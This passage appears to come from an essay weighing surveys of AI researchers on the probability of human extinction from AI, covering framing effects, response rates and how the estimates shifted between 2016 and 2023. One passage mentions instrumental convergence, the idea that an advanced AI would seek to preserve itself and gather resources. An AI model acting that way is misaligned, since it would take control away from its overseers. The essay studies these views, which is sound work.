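The five-outcome question, the other source of "half", held up less well than the first. The share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, a drop more than four times the difference that chance typically produces between samples of these sizes. The mean fell from 14% to 9%. "Nearly half" fairly described the 2022 answers but not the 2023 ones.

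It isn't clear why the 2023 figure was lower. One possible reason is that many people quit the 2022 survey partway. If everyone who left before this question were counted as answering below 10%, the 2022 figure would fall to 36%, close to the 2023 result. But the same people were missing from the 2022 extinction questions, and the answers to those barely changed between the surveys. The four new venues could also have made a difference. Grace and colleagues' detailed comparison of old and new venues can't rule this out, because it covers only forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones.

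The 2022 questions had no time limit, and the 100-year version adds one. Adding the limit lowered the share of respondents who put the chance at 10% or more only from 47% to 41%. Unless respondents overlooked the limit, most of those who gave high answers were thinking of the next 100 years.

A comparison within the 2023 survey is less reassuring. In the five-outcome question, "extremely bad" should cover both extinction and permanent disempowerment, and people answering it had to assume HLMI, which ought to raise the estimate further. Yet the mean for that outcome was 9%, against 16% on the general extinction question, which was answered by a random subset of the five-outcome respondents. People seem to have given disaster a lower probability when it was one of five outcomes than when it was the only one asked about, which is a large framing effect.

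The 2016 survey did not include the extinction questions, but several others have stayed the same in all three rounds.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median for "extremely good" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median, general extinction question | Not asked | 5% | 5% |
| Median, control question | Not asked | 10% | 10% |
| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
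| Respondents who want more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

(The 2060 comes from the journal paper. AI Impacts first reported 2059.)

The median stayed at 5%, but a median can stay at a popular round number like 5% while opinions change. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who put the chance at 10% or more fell by ten percentage points without changing the median. Respondents also came to expect HLMI 13 years sooner, with no visible effect on their estimates of extinction.

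AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. In the survey's FAQ, which the AI Impacts blog dates to 31 October 2025, Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon". They do not seem to have come out since. In March 2026, the creator of a bet on the next survey's median was still waiting for them, according to *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a page on the betting site Manifold. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a paper from November, asked 241 AI models the general extinction question and still used the 2023 answers as its measure of what human researchers think.

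### Surveys by other teams

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues ran the survey most like AI Impacts' own. Grace and colleagues report that it went to 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and that 524 (20%) took part. Respondents gave probabilities for the same five outcomes of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as in AI Impacts' survey, and their median for "extremely bad" was 2%.

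The 2019 survey by Zhang's team can be compared directly with the five-outcome question of 2022, because the conferences and outcomes were the same, and its median was lower. At least half of the 2019 respondents gave 2% or less, so nobody could have said that half of them saw a 10% chance of catastrophe. Zhang and a teammate, Dafoe, had worked with Grace on the 2016 survey, so a hostile team doesn't explain the lower result. It is odd, though, that the median was 5% in 2016, 2% in 2019 and 5% again in 2022. Grace and colleagues call their results "broadly in line" with earlier expert surveys, but add that those surveys "differ substantially from each other", so a wide range of results would be broadly in line with them.

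Other surveys from about the same time asked different questions. In 2022, Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in computational linguistics, the branch of AI that deals with human language, and got 327 answers from a target population of 6,323, about 5%. Of these, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That is a large minority for such a grim statement, but it can't be converted into a probability, because one person may call a 1% chance plausible while another may not use the word even for a 20% chance. The Generation Lab's 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors is even less comparable. It asked how they felt about where "we will land with AI in the end", and 72% were optimistic and 17% pessimistic.

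Karger and colleagues asked only about extinction, with a deadline of 2100. Their 2022 study included 59 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats, and 88 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. The AI experts' median was 3%, with a confidence interval from 0.5% to 10%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The narrower outcome and the deadline should both push the answers below those in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, so the AI experts' 3% is compatible with that survey's 5%. The superforecasters' figure is harder to reconcile with it. They know less about AI than the experts but more about forecasting, and it isn't obvious which matters more for an event with no precedent.

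The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) had 4,260 respondents in the summer of 2024, more than any of AI Impacts' surveys. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% said AI has more benefits than risks, 33% said the two are about equal, and 9% said the risks are greater. These figures don't conflict with the extinction statistic, though people sometimes set them against it. Someone can think AI will probably do more good than harm and still see a 10% chance that it causes human extinction. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, too, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones.

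Grace thinks the UCL survey is the weaker of the two. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she puts its response rate at 4% and says the UCL team wasn't transparent about how it chose whom to invite. She adds that the team reported no efforts to reduce or measure non-response bias and apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. A 4% response rate does leave more room for bias than her own survey's 15%, though she is judging a rival. The UCL team also had a different aim. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team says the value of the answers to its open question about worries "lay not in their predictive power" but in showing how people close to the technology see its risks.

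Field (2025), a smaller survey, asked 111 AI experts about their views to learn why they disagree. They fell into two groups, according to the website Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). One group sees AI as a "controllable tool", while the other sees it as an "uncontrollable agent" and takes the danger of extinction much more seriously. Only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that an advanced system would try to preserve itself and gather resources because both help with almost any goal. Intelligibberish also reports that the people who know most about AI safety theory are the most worried. This may be because the arguments are convincing or because worried people are more likely to read them. Field's sample is too small to estimate how common either view is among researchers, but the split suggests that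 an average of their answers may reflect the views of very few of them.

Two studies from 2026 are more recent, but they did not repeat the question, and neither result is a probability of extinction. *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (University of Queensland, 2026) describes a survey by researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT of 272 experts from industry, academia, government and the community. It calls them "AI risk experts", so they are not a sample of AI researchers in general. MIT Sloan describes the work as a Delphi study, a method in which experts usually answer in several rounds and see a summary of one another's views in between. It reports that the experts judged catastrophic risks from AI to be far above the levels that safety standards normally tolerate. In November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*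 (2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic, but the two questions differ too much for the gap to prove that researchers changed their minds.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, an example of extreme self-selection. It used a slightly altered form of the general extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, around ten times the researchers' 5%. Self-selection can't account for all of the gap, because the audience was a different kind of group, answered more than two years later, and chose from ranges. Still, a median as low as 5% would be surprising if most of AI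 Impacts' respondents had taken part because of the subject.

### What the estimates are worth

All these surveys depend on people meaning something by an answer like "5%". Karger and colleagues tested this on college graduates with no special knowledge of AI. Some of them first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave the chance of an AI catastrophe in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than those given in the ordinary way by a factor of almost a million, a reduction that would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

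If AI researchers are equally suggestible, the 2022 medians are nearly worthless as measurements of risk. Grace doubts that they are. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she points out that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or far more, and it is hard to believe that they all meant a minuscule chance. She knows of only one study that found the effect, and says that even if it is real, the lower answers may be no more reliable than the higher ones.

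The last point seems right. The lightning example hints at what size of answer to give, and the experiment changed the examples and the format together, so we can't tell which mattered. Grace also argues that people who have thought a lot about advanced AI give similar or higher numbers, even though they should have come across plenty of rare risks by then. That argument is weaker, because they may have thought about AI so much because they were worried about it. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect "might apply" to their own respondents, though perhaps less strongly given their training. AI Impacts could test this by asking a random half of its next sample to answer in odds.

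The survey's own results are evidence that wording can change respondents' answers a lot. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defines by tasks, by 2047. When asked about occupations instead, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. A difference between 5% and 10% on extinction is small by comparison.

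Grace and colleagues note that an average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate. This works when the errors are independent, as when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox and the high and low guesses cancel out. AI researchers read many of the same papers and have seen the same films, so they may err in the same direction, and a larger sample would not correct that.

Grace agrees more than one might expect with Dietterich's call, in Scientific American, for careful analysis of particular risks. She writes in her FAQ that the numbers are often a reason for "urgent more dedicated analysis" and not something to act on exactly as they stand. Her main reason for collecting guesses in the meantime is to refute the idea that nobody in the field is worried. The guesses don't have to be accurate for that, because a researcher who answers 10% is worried whatever the true risk is.

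Answers that involve no probabilities support her on this. In 2022, 68% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority than it had. The 2023 survey asked about a problem described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that an advanced AI may give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". 54% gave its importance one of the top two ratings. But most of this worry was mild. Respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on Russell's problem now than on other problems in AI, and in 2022, 59% said people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

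In 2026, Axios and other outlets widely reported estimates by named people. These estimates differ from survey results because journalists choose the people for their prominence or views, not to represent the field.

The 2022 answers are also old. The survey closed almost four months before ChatGPT came out, when few people outside the field had used such a system. Respondents' date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the next 14 months. In September 2026, Axios wrote that the world behind such estimates had "changed dramatically in just a year". The 2022 figures record what some researchers thought before these changes and are not a reliable guide to how opinion has shifted since. In the first year after ChatGPT, the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance went down, though more capable AI might be expected to make researchers more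 afraid.
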